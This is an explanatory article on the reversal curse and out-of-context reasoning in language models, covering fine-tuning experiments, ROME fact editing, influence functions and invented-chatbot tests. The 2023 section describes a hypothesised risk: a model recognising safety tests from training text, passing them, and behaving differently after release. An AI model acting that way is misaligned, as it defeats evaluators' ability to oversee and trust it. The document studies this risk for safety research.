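# The reversal curse and out-of-context inference: did any theory predict how language models generalize?

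## How facts enter a language model, and what it means to predict generalization

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text by assigning a probability to every possible token. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by choosing one token at a time based on these probabilities. Nearly everything the model can state about the world comes from its training text.

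In 2023 researchers found that models can often use facts learned this way in only one direction. After training on "A is B", a model often fails a question whose answer is A, even when it can answer the matching question whose answer is B. This failure is called the reversal curse. A result from 2024 seems to point the other way. After training on thousands of scattered clues, none of which states the fact behind them, models can sometimes name that fact. By 2025 some models could also describe habits they had picked up in training, even though no training text had mentioned those habits.

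The reversal result and the scattered-clues result were both reported as surprising. Did any theory of how language models learn predict both the failures and the successes before anyone observed them, or did the theories all come afterwards? Answering this requires some knowledge of what training does to a model and a fairly strict definition of prediction.

### What training does with one sentence

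*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example sentence about an invented composer: "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." An autoregressive language model, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, reads the sentence from left to right, predicting each token from the tokens before it.

Training turns the sentence into a row of small prediction problems. From "Uriah" the model has to predict "Hawthorne", from "Uriah Hawthorne" it has to predict "is", and so on up to "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of", where the right continuation is "Abyssal". (Real tokens are often shorter than words, which makes no difference here.) The loss at each position, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the model gives "Abyssal"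 a probability of one in a thousand. The loss at that position is then about 6.9. At a probability of one half it would be about 0.7, and at certainty zero. The loss is therefore a measure of surprise, and for a longer text it is the average over all T predictions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Whatever the model predicted at one position, the next problem starts from the true words of the text and not from the model's guess.

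The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and relative size of the change that would lower the loss on this sentence. Training adjusts the weights slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. After enough steps, "Abyssal" becomes a likely continuation of "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of", and in that sense the fact is in the weights.

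No term of the sum contains the probability of "Uriah Hawthorne" given "*Abyssal Melodies*". The model could still learn to answer the reverse question, because it uses the same weights for all its predictions, and a gradient step that lowers the loss on this sentence also changes the probabilities of sentences that never occurred in the training data. Generalization consists of these changes, and some are useful. For example, after training on a fact in one wording, a model can often answer a question in another. The formula for the loss does not determine whether a step on "A is B" also makes A more likely after B. Finding out requires an experiment or a theory of how gradient steps change the weights.

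Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and experimenters use it to control which facts a model is trained on. Nobody outside the company knows exactly which sentences about Tom Cruise were in a commercial model's pretraining data, or in which order those sentences put the names. If experimenters invent a composer and fine-tune a model on a few thousand sentences, they know every sentence in which the fact about that composer appeared.

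### In the prompt or in the weights

A user can also give a model a fact by typing it into the prompt. Such text is called in-context, and as Jurafsky and Martin stress, it doesn't change the weights. It changes only the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing the text. A fact in the weights remains available in every later conversation, but the model then has no sentence in the prompt to refer to.

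The difference is large in practice. Berglund and colleagues put their invented facts into the prompt, together with three worked examples of reversal, and asked the models to reverse each fact. GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights reversed every fact correctly, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction. These models can therefore reverse a statement, so a lack of that ability does not explain what goes wrong after training on such facts.

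Inference from facts in a model's weights is called out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Owain Evans, 2026), a short primer by a co-author of many of the experiments, applies the term to cases where a model reaches an answer that takes "non-trivial reasoning", though none of that reasoning appears in the text the model is reading or writing. For example, when asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and told to answer immediately, a model replies "Camilo José Cela". It has to link Swift to 1989 and 1989 to Cela, but it writes down neither link. In the in-context version, the model first writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year, then answers. Both facts come from the weights in both versions, which differ only in whether the model writes out the steps.

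In an earlier talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) put more emphasis on where the premises appear. If a prompt contains "A implies B" and "A", a good model can easily answer whether B is true. In the out-of-context version, the two premises are in separate training documents, the prompt contains only the question, and the model must answer without writing out any steps. Evans suggested testing this with invented material, such as a video-game character who earns 15 points by sitting on a red box. Before showing any data, he asked his audience to guess whether models could do it.

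The two versions combined give the definition that matters for the reversal curse and its successors. In this sense, out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion whose premises appeared only in training and whose steps are not written anywhere. Evans's own list is wider, since it includes arithmetic without intermediate steps, where the numbers are in the prompt. He also notes that other definitions exist.

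A model could make the inference either when it answers the question or during training. In the first case, it retrieves the separate facts and combines them while computing its answer. In the second, training has already combined them, and the model retrieves only the conclusion. Evans thought the first implausible for long chains, since a model would have to retrieve a hundred premises in sequence before answering yes or no. The model may also have memorized the answer from training text that stated it outright. According to the primer, researchers often cannot rule this out, and the best they can do is pick pairs, like Swift and Cela, that are unlikely to appear together anywhere.

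### Reverse questions and hidden facts

A forward query follows the order of the training text ("Who is Uriah Hawthorne?"), and a reverse query goes against it ("Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?"). "A is B" is shorthand, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains its limits. The relation need not be "is", and a fair reverse query uses the inverse relation, so "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes a question about Pfeiffer's son. Swapping the words is not always valid, since "a tiger is a cat" does not imply that a cat is a tiger. When the reverse query is fair, the curse in its strict form means that a model given the description assigns the right name no higher probability than a name picked at random.

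In other cases, models succeed at out-of-context inference. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and compass directions between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 km away. Together, these measurements identify the city as Paris, though no training document names it. When asked afterwards which country City 50337 is in, or what people eat there, the models beat the baselines. The city's identity is a latent fact, meaning that it explains the training examples but is not stated in any of them. Inferring such a fact is inductive out-of-context reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable, especially when smaller models have to infer complicated latent facts.

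A latent fact can also be about the model itself. Evans cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to choose risky options in financial decisions. The word "risk" never appeared in the data, but the model then described itself as "risk-loving". This is behavioural self-description, in which a model correctly describes a behaviour it learned in training, even though the training data never described that behaviour.

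### What counts as a prediction

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) aims to predict how strongly a trait in the fine-tuning data, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), will show up in subject areas the data didn't cover. The base model, dataset, training settings and test domain are given, and the task is to predict a number for the trait's strength in that domain.

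To be testable, a forecast about reversal or latent facts has to include the training data, the test question, the direction and size of the expected result, and a date. For example, a good forecast of the reversal failure in 2022 might have been that if GPT-3 were fine-tuned on thirty invented facts with the name always before the description, it would produce the name less than 5% of the time when asked for it given the description.

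The size of an effect is the easiest part of a prediction to leave out, but it matters a lot. Somebody could easily have guessed that backward recall would be harder than forward recall for models, because it is harder for people, who are slow to recite the alphabet from Z to A. That guess is right about which is harder, but it doesn't imply a success rate near zero, and Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in humans as stark.

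*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models forecast the final loss of a training run from the part of the curve before a cutoff. In one run, the loss was 0.625 at the cutoff and 0.526 at the end. From the curve alone, Claude Opus 5 forecast 0.535. When the prompt also described the run, including its ten passes over the same data, it forecast 0.210, a fall about four times the actual one. Both forecasts were right that the loss would fall, so a score based only on direction would rate them equally.

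The date is meant to show that the forecaster did not yet know the answer, but publication dates can mislead about that. Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, who co-wrote *The Reversal Curse*, had come across the effect while working on an earlier paper. Anything they wrote about it between then and the paper's release in September 2023 would look like a forecast to an outsider, even though they already knew the result. Withholding the results from the forecaster serves the same purpose as a date. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how training for one trait would shift others. The model could see the test definitions but not the results.

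Few statements about language models meet this standard, and some of those that fall short are still worth having. The record contains four kinds:

1. A forecast, with the contents listed above, from before its author knew the result.
2. A general theory (or an earlier body of measurements) that implied the result, though nobody drew the implication at the time.
3. An explanation after the fact, which someone first gave once the result was out.
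4. A later claim not to have been surprised.

Implied results are the hardest to judge, because hindsight makes it easy to supply a step the theory lacked. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's output, and found that examples in the matching order had far more influence than examples in the reverse order. Berglund and colleagues, who already had their own result, remark in an appendix that these measurements "would predict" a failure to generalize in a model that had seen its facts in only one direction. The 2026 primer goes further and credits Grosse's group with co-discovering the curse. A theory deserves some credit for what follows from it, provided that the derivation uses only what the theory contained at the time.

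An explanation after the fact may well be correct, but it has to be tested on cases other than the one that prompted it. Berglund and colleagues briefly suggested that the gradient step on "A is B" is "myopic", because it depends on predicting B from A and takes no account of a later need to predict A from B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training objectives and found that reversal succeeds only when the model is trained to predict A itself, which is roughly what this explanation would lead us to expect.

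Anyone can claim not to have been surprised, whatever the result. Such a claim is mainly useful for finding something the person may have written earlier that itself belongs on the list. It also fits poorly with how researchers describe their own experience. Hunter and colleagues write that the research community has "repeatedly been surprised", and they cite both failures to generalize and generalization far beyond the training data.

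### Why one theory has to face both results

Language models sometimes generalize more than expected and sometimes less, which is a problem for any theory based on one result at a time. The view that they generalize well fits the risk-loving model and the model that identified City 50337 as Paris after training on distances, but it wrongly predicts that models can reverse the facts they learn. The view that they only memorize correctly predicts the reversal failure but can't explain how a model identified Paris. Anyone willing to use either view can account for every outcome, but only by choosing between them after seeing the result.

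How hard an inference is for people is also a poor guide to whether models will make it. Models fail at reversal, which Berglund and colleagues describe as so basic a form of generalization that it seems trivial. Yet they can often identify a city from some 5,000 noisy measurements, a task for which a person would need a map and a lot of time.

A theory that covers both cases needs to identify a property of the training data or the test question that differs between them and can be checked before running the test. It should also predict roughly where the successes stop. In the *Connecting the Dots* experiments, the models never learned certain mathematical functions, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the two were compared. With such a theory, a reader in 2022 could have predicted which test the model would fail from the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne and the list of distances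 to City 50337, without training anything.

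## Before September 2023: signs that stored facts run in one direction

By 2022, a published study had directly tested whether a language model could reverse a fact it had learned, and the model passed. The hints that GPT-style models would fail came mostly from research on other problems, such as where a model stores its facts, how to change one of them, and which training documents contributed to an answer.

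### A model that reversed too much

In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020), Kassner, Krojer and Schütze trained the language model BERT from scratch on artificial facts. BERT learns to fill in randomly hidden words in a sentence using the words on both sides of each gap, so it is not autoregressive.

Each fact linked a subject to an object through a relation, with meaningless strings in place of real names. The researchers wanted to know which logical rules BERT could pick up from examples. To test symmetry, they generated facts of the form "e r f", and for half of the relations they also generated the reverse, "f r e". They put 90% of the reversed facts into the training text and kept the other 10% for the test, in which BERT read "f r" followed by a gap and had to fill in e. They tested five other rules in much the same way:

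| Rule | Example | Precision on unseen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.40% |
| Equivalence | A bird can fly, so a bird is able to fly | 98.28% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.21% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 80.53% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.54% |
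| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01% |

The prompt never contained the premise, so this was out-of-context reasoning. Kassner and colleagues present the premise's absence from the prompt as the main difference from earlier work. BERT was close to perfect on symmetry.

However, BERT had not really learned the rule. When the researchers asked for the reverse of facts from relations that linked entities at random, it gave the reverse in close to 100% of cases. They then added relations with plenty of evidence against symmetry, in which the same entity appeared as subject in some facts and as object in others, but never in a mirrored pair. BERT treated only 14.85% of the unseen facts from these relations as non-symmetric. A similar change to the inversion experiment cut precision from 87% to 17%.

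Kassner and colleagues concluded that neural language models easily learn that the order of subject and object doesn't matter, but have trouble learning that this holds for only some relations. They thought people probably have the opposite bias, since the vast majority of English verbs are asymmetric. They also warned that the finding might not hold for much larger training sets. Their conclusion would have led a reader to expect GPT-3 to reverse facts more than it does.

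The likely reason is the training objective. When BERT trains on "e r f", the hidden word is sometimes e, so BERT gets practice at producing e from "r f". An autoregressive model trained on the same sentence never gets that practice. The examples in both orders don't seem to explain the difference, because Berglund and colleagues later gave autoregressive models facts in both orders too, and this did not help the models reverse other facts. In 2020 nobody had a particular reason to distinguish the two kinds of model on this point, and Kassner and colleagues wrote about "neural language models" in general.

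The study did show later experimenters how to run such a test. Kassner and colleagues also tried BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on real facts. For "shares borders with", the answers were consistent in both directions in 152 cases and inconsistent in 2. For which of two countries is larger or smaller, they were consistent in 54 cases and inconsistent in 99. But the models may have memorized some real facts in both directions. A Google search for "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" gave 54,800 hits, and one for "indonesia's capital is jakarta" gave 1,290. Kassner and colleagues called it futile to try to tell memorization from inference in real text, so they had used invented facts.

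The failure on composition also matters here, because composition requires the model to combine two remembered facts. Longer training didn't help. Precision rose to a peak of 76% only when the researchers sorted the entities into groups whose members behaved alike and added facts about which entities shared a group. So even in 2020, a model's ability to infer something from its weights depended heavily on how the training data was organized.

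### Layers as key-value memories

BERT and GPT are both transformers, a network design that alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. Feed-forward layers process each position separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues proposed a way to read the feed-forward layers as a store of associations. Leaving out some constants, a layer computes

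$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x}K^{\top})\,V$$

Here **x** is a list of numbers that represents the text up to the current position. Each row of the matrix *K* is a key, and the corresponding row of *V* is its value. The layer multiplies **x** by every key to get a score for how well they match. The function *f* typically sets negative scores to zero. The layer then multiplies each value by its score and adds the results.

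Suppose one key matches text that ends in "Eiffel Tower", and its value makes the model more likely to predict "Paris" later. A prompt about the Eiffel Tower might score 4 on that key, so the layer adds four times the value to its output. A prompt about Paris might score −1, which *f* turns into zero, so the value adds nothing to the output. Unlike older neural memory designs, a feed-forward layer doesn't make the scores sum to one, so any number of memories can contribute at once.

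The layer compares its input only with the keys, so "Paris" in the prompt doesn't match the value that stands for Paris. This formula describes how a trained layer computes its output, but not which pairs training will write into it. Training on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" could in principle create a second pair, with a key for Paris and a value for the tower. The formula alone therefore doesn't predict the reversal curse, although some people read it that way after September 2023. To forecast the curse from the formula, someone in 2021 would have had to assume most of the forecast itself, namely that gradient descent writes only the pair that follows the sentence's order, with a key for the tower and a value for Paris.

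*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the key-value reading and treats the layer as a module that retrieves knowledge.

### Editing one fact in GPT

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where autoregressive models store individual facts. They ran each factual prompt through the model three times. In the clean run, the model might read "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predict "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", which usually damaged the prediction. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the clean run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that state carried information the answer depended on.

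They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that position, the feed-forward layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and output stored information about it, and that attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

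To test the idea, they tried to change a fact by changing one matrix in one layer. Their method, ROME (short for Rank-One Model Editing), takes three steps. To move the Space Needle to Paris, for example, it works like this:

1. Find the key. The program runs the model on texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random opening, and averages the layer's internal activity at the last token. The result is the key *k*\*.
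2. Find the value. The program searches for an output *v*\* that, placed at that position, makes the model predict "Paris" as the location. A second term in the search penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. Change the matrix *W*, which turns keys into values, so that *k*\* now produces *v*\* while other keys keep their old values as nearly as possible.

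The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

*C* is a matrix that records how keys typically vary, which the researchers estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula also gives the effect of the edit on any other key *k*:

$$\hat Wk-Wk=(v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

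The fraction equals one when *k* is the edited key and is close to zero when *k* has little in common with it. A prompt that mentions Paris but not the Space Needle will usually produce an unrelated key, so the edit hardly affects it. Even if a prompt did trigger the edit, the edit would make "Paris" more likely, because the search in step 2 optimized for that word, and nothing in the procedure makes "Space Needle" more likely.

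Edited facts did carry over to new wordings. An early version of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports that after an edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one for 99.9% of the edited statements and 88.6% of their paraphrases, up from 22.2% and 24.7% before. On the project page, the team wrote that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome applies the change in very different contexts and doesn't just repeat the sentence.

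Reversal was the exception, and Meng and colleagues list it among the limitations in the version of 13 January 2023. They write that the edited associations are "directional", so changing a fact in both orders takes two edits. The limitations section of the early version warns only that edited models guess plausible new facts without any basis. The remark about direction was therefore public at least eight months before the reversal curse had a name, but it concerned an editing tool, and Meng and colleagues did not use it to predict how models trained in the ordinary way would behave.

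### The tower in Rome

Jacques Thibodeau tested the limits of ROME in 2022, mostly on GPT-2, and described the results in *But is it really in Rome?*. After he edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered a question about how to get to the tower with directions past the Colosseum. But when he prompted it with "The famous tower in Rome is called the", it continued with "Colosseum", as if he had never made the edit. He tried the same inversion on many other facts and got the same result each time.

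The edits depended on the exact name used in the prompt. After Thibodeau changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, prompts containing "Jeff Bezos" produced French every time, but a prompt about "the founder of Amazon" produced Spanish. An edit to where cheese comes from had no effect on answers about "fromage", though similar edits sometimes changed answers about "cheddar" and other cheeses.

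Most of this is weak evidence about training. ROME writes a one-way association by design, so the failure on prompts about Rome follows from the formula. Thibodeau's test with Paris is more informative. The edited model still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower", and in one case the completion went on to place the tower in Rome. The answer must therefore have come from an association other than the one ROME had overwritten, or from a copy in another layer. This suggests that ordinary pretraining had stored the two directions separately. It doesn't show what happens when the training text contains only one direction, because text about the Eiffel Tower surely contains both.

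In a few sentences, Thibodeau went beyond editing. He suggested that what people regard as one fact may be several facts for a transformer, perhaps because transformers process text in one direction, and that bidirectional models might be different. Of the pre-2023 writing covered here, this comes closest to a general forecast. A reader could have predicted from it that GPT trained on "A is B" would not learn "B is A", but that BERT would. But he offered it as a possibility, with no experiment in mind and no estimate of the effect's size. He also wrote that many people in his field were surprised when he told them about ROME's limitations, so the idea was evidently not common knowledge.

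In the online discussion of the September 2023 post by Berglund and colleagues, one commenter wrote that they had wondered about the phenomenon "ever since it was mentioned in the ROME paper". There's no reason to doubt this, but it doesn't show which outcome the commenter expected.

### Backward recall in people and other primates

Thibodeau contrasted the model with a person, who on hearing that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would immediately know the fact in both directions. Human memory is less symmetrical than that. Intelligence tests have long included repeating a string of digits forwards and then backwards, and most people manage fewer backwards. This is only loosely comparable to a trained model's recall, because the person has just heard the digits. The task is more like reversing a sentence in the prompt than recalling a fact from training.

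For facts in long-term memory, the evidence in the debate was mostly anecdotal. In the same discussion, a co-author of the reversal paper guessed that people also learn in one direction, but called this highly speculative. We can't easily recite a poem backwards. When we know a fact both ways, it may be because we rehearsed it both ways, as a language student might repeat "casa, house, casa, house". Two other commenters disagreed about how people would answer the question about Tom Cruise's mother. One predicted that people would show the same asymmetry as the models. The other expected them to do better on the reverse question, since many people would recognize the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer without being able to produce it.

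Berglund and colleagues also cite work on primates by van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2023), who found that the animals often fail to transfer what they have learned in one temporal order to the other. Like the difficulty of reciting the alphabet backward, such findings could have supported a guess about which direction is harder, but not a prediction that language models would perform at chance in that direction.

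### Measuring influence in both orders

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, offer a way to estimate how training on one sentence changes a model's answers, without retraining the model. Suppose training had given one sentence *z* slightly more weight. The influence of *z* on an answer is the rate at which the log-probability of that answer would have changed. For a fully trained model this comes to, apart from a constant factor,

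$$\mathcal I(z)=\nabla\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(z)$$

The right-hand gradient is the direction the weights would have to move to make the training sentence more likely, and the left-hand gradient is the direction that would make the answer more likely. *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse corrects for some directions being much easier to move in than others. The influence is large and positive if the two directions agree, and near zero if they are unrelated. In a large model *H* is far too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

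Grosse and colleagues applied the technique to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (August 2023). In one test, they prompted for the name of the first President of the Republic of Astrobia, an invented country, with the invented answer Zorald Pfaff. They then estimated the influence of different versions of a training sentence. Versions that put the office before the name, as the prompt did, had consistently high influence. Versions that began with the name had consistently lower but nonzero influence.

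They then removed the words "first President of the Republic of Astrobia" from the flipped sentence, and its influence stayed the same. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone. Training on the flipped sentence would make the model slightly more likely to write "Zorald Pfaff", but no more likely to connect him with the presidency. An experiment with other invented words showed the same pattern. Removing "gleem" from a sentence made essentially no difference to its influence when "hydrogenium and oxium", the words that belonged with it, had been moved to the front.

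The effect also showed up in translation. Grosse and colleagues used a model with 52 billion weights and prompts that required translating an English statement into Mandarin. When they flipped the training sequences so that the Mandarin came first, their influence fell by at least a factor of ten. For some sequences, they thought the remaining influence might be random noise. An English sentence and its translation mean the same thing in either order, so the logic of the relation can't explain the asymmetry.

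This is much stronger evidence than the editing experiments, because it concerns gradients on ordinary sentences. The tenfold drop alone would not imply the reversal curse, because if influence adds up over repeated examples, a model might make up for a weak effect by training on more sentences. The deletion test is stronger evidence for the curse. If a model learns only the name from a sentence, training on more copies of it will not teach the relation. Anyone who took that result at face value in August 2023 could have predicted that a model trained on invented facts in one order would do no better than chance when tested in the other.

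Grosse and colleagues reported the pattern as a measurement and did not predict how models would answer questions. Their influence estimates are also approximations, so the experiment with real training was still worth doing.

In the September 2023 discussion, Evans wrote that three concurrent projects had independently discovered the curse "in some form". They were his own group's work on inference from training documents, the influence study, and a project by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues on how models treat reliable and unreliable definitions. Evans called the curse a basic result "once you start exploring this space". All three groups found it while studying what models infer from their training data, which suggests that it had been easy to find for some time. But when a co-author of the reversal paper asked AI researchers about the effect before publication, many of them were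 surprised.

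## 2023: the first tests of inference from separate training documents

One of the three groups that came across the reversal failure in 2023 began with a worry about safety tests. Developers test a language model before releasing it, and papers, code and online discussions about those tests end up in the training text of later models. A model that could connect such a description with a prompt might recognize the prompt as a test, give the answers that pass, and behave differently after release. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) investigated how close models were to being able to do this. Seven of the eight authors also wrote *The Reversal Curse*, published later that month.

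They call the dangerous ability situational awareness. A model has it if it knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like itself, can recognize which of these stages it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. They illustrate the last condition by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. In a later interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans said situational awareness is very important, though not absolutely necessary, for a model to behave well in tests so that it can do harm afterwards.

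Berglund and colleagues thought that models like GPT-3 had a weak form of situational awareness at best, which left little to measure. They instead studied out-of-context reasoning, an ingredient of situational awareness that small models might already have to some degree, hoping to extrapolate to larger ones. In his December 2023 talk, Evans said that if models are good at out-of-context reasoning, removing dangerous facts from the training text may not be enough, because a model could guess them from what remains. He added that models without this ability have to write out their reasoning to reach new conclusions, which lets people read it.

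### Seven invented chatbots

The team invented seven chatbots, each with an animal's name and one habit. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of the habits, and then gave each model a chatbot's name and a question. Pangolin's habit, for instance, was answering in German, so a model given the name Pangolin and a question about the weather had to answer in German, although the prompt didn't mention German.

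The first attempt failed. The fine-tuning data contained one description of each chatbot, copied 300 times. After fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 model responded correctly in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% before, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the automatic scoring.

They then had ChatGPT reword each description 300 times ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin") and checked that no rewording gave an example of the habit. Accuracy rose to 17%. It reached 37% when they also added descriptions of three extra chatbots and 50 examples of each one's behaviour, which gave the model evidence that a description predicts what a chatbot does. The examples did not help without the rewordings. In datasets of the same size, accuracy was about zero when all the descriptions were copies of the originals, and clearly above the untrained model's when a tenth were rewordings.

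The average of 37% hides large differences between the tasks:

| Chatbot | Habit | Largest GPT-3 | Smallest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 60% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 0% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Judges whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 10% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10% | 0% |
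| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Quokka's habit is the weakest evidence of inference, because the model only has to produce a sentence that appeared next to Quokka's name in training. A commenter raised this objection under *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, the forum post that announced the results. A co-author replied that when they repeated the experiment with other tasks, none of them like Quokka's, the second-smallest GPT-3 model still beat the smallest. Aardvark's score is harder to explain by association, because the fine-tuning documents described Aardvark as giving calling codes but contained no codes. The model had to apply the description to countries and codes it knew from pretraining.

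Accuracy rose with size across the four GPT-3 models, from 10% for the smallest to 14%, 29% and 37%. Even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions almost perfectly, so the larger models were better at acting on them. But larger models are also better at these tasks when the instructions are in the prompt, and between the two largest GPT-3 models, accuracy grew faster with instructions in the prompt than without them. Evans said in his talk that after a rough allowance for this, out-of-context performance did not improve very much with scale. He said of the wider evidence that scale seemed to matter "less than we expected".

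### Combining two documents

In a harder version, the prompt referred to the chatbot only as "Latent's AI assistant". Separate training documents said that Latent, an invented company, had released Pangolin. None of the documents that mentioned Latent mentioned German, so the model had to connect Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin to German without writing out any intermediate steps.

The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%. Most scores were close to zero, but with one prompt format the GPT-3 models answered more than half the questions in German. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this. Oddly, the largest GPT-3 model scored zero on German in the easier version, which used a different prompt format. The wording of the prompt can evidently affect whether a model appears to make an inference.

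Even a weak ability of this kind can have a large effect if later training rewards it. The team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions and then applied reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The prompts asked for Pangolin's review of a film and did not mention German. A review earned up to 1 point for being positive and 10 more for being in German. After 500 training steps, the model answered in German 88% of the time. A control model, fine-tuned on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin, never learned to earn the bonus.

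None of this tests whether a model has any knowledge of itself, as the authors acknowledged in the forum discussion. Direct tests came later. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes one of them, a 2024 benchmark by Laine and colleagues with over 13,000 questions on situational awareness.

### Stricter scoring and stranger rewordings

A researcher outside the team, with advice from Evans, spent a few weeks extending the chatbot experiments and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. The most important change was stricter scoring. The original scoring accepted "The calling code is +61" as Aardvark's answer for Australia, but writing "calling code" is an intermediate step that reduces the rest to ordinary recall. When only a bare "+61" counted, accuracy fell from 34% to 17%. It returned to about the original level when the prompt included a few examples of bare answers.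 The model could apparently make the inference without the written step, but needed to be shown the format.

The follow-up also tested more elaborate rewordings, in which GPT-4 turned the descriptions into poems, reports and other formats. These helped a lot with calling codes and raised the German task from zero to 20%. Three of the seven tasks did not benefit, and adding more rewordings had no effect.

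Six new tasks gave poorer results. They included naming the month of a holiday and giving an object's shape if its name was in capitals and its colour otherwise. The largest model improved on only two of them, probably the easiest. Unlike most of the new tasks, the original ones, such as answering in German or judging sentiment, have short names and are common in pretraining text. So the original experiments may mostly show that a model can link a chatbot's name to a skill it already has. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5, a newer model, also gave disappointing results, partly because the model tended to write out its reasoning.

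### Learning which definitions to trust

Real training text contains errors, so a model that learns about the world or itself from documents would benefit from distinguishing reliable documents from unreliable ones. Berglund and colleagues ran a small test with two invented news sources that disagreed about what each chatbot does. For some chatbots, further documents confirmed one source's version. The team then asked GPT-3 about the other chatbots. When one source had been right 75% of the time, the model gave that source's version in 92% of cases.

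Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied the question in more depth. An early version was online by June 2023, and the chatbot team took the term "out-of-context" from it. The main experiment used Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion weights, and facts about 4,000 famous people:

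1. In the first stage, the model trains on definitions and on questions with answers. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" consists of a tag, an alias and a name. The questions use only the alias, so the answer to "What did xyz do?" is "Queen". There are two tags, both random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always fit the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag never do: one might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers about "abc" are false of Socrates.
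2. In the second stage, the model trains only on new definitions, with new aliases and new people. Some have the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, but there are no questions.
3. The researchers then ask questions about the new aliases.

The model answered more of these questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions with different random strings. The training loss was practically the same for both tags, so the model had memorized both kinds of definition about equally well, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering other questions. The first stage of training had changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this effect implicit meta-learning.

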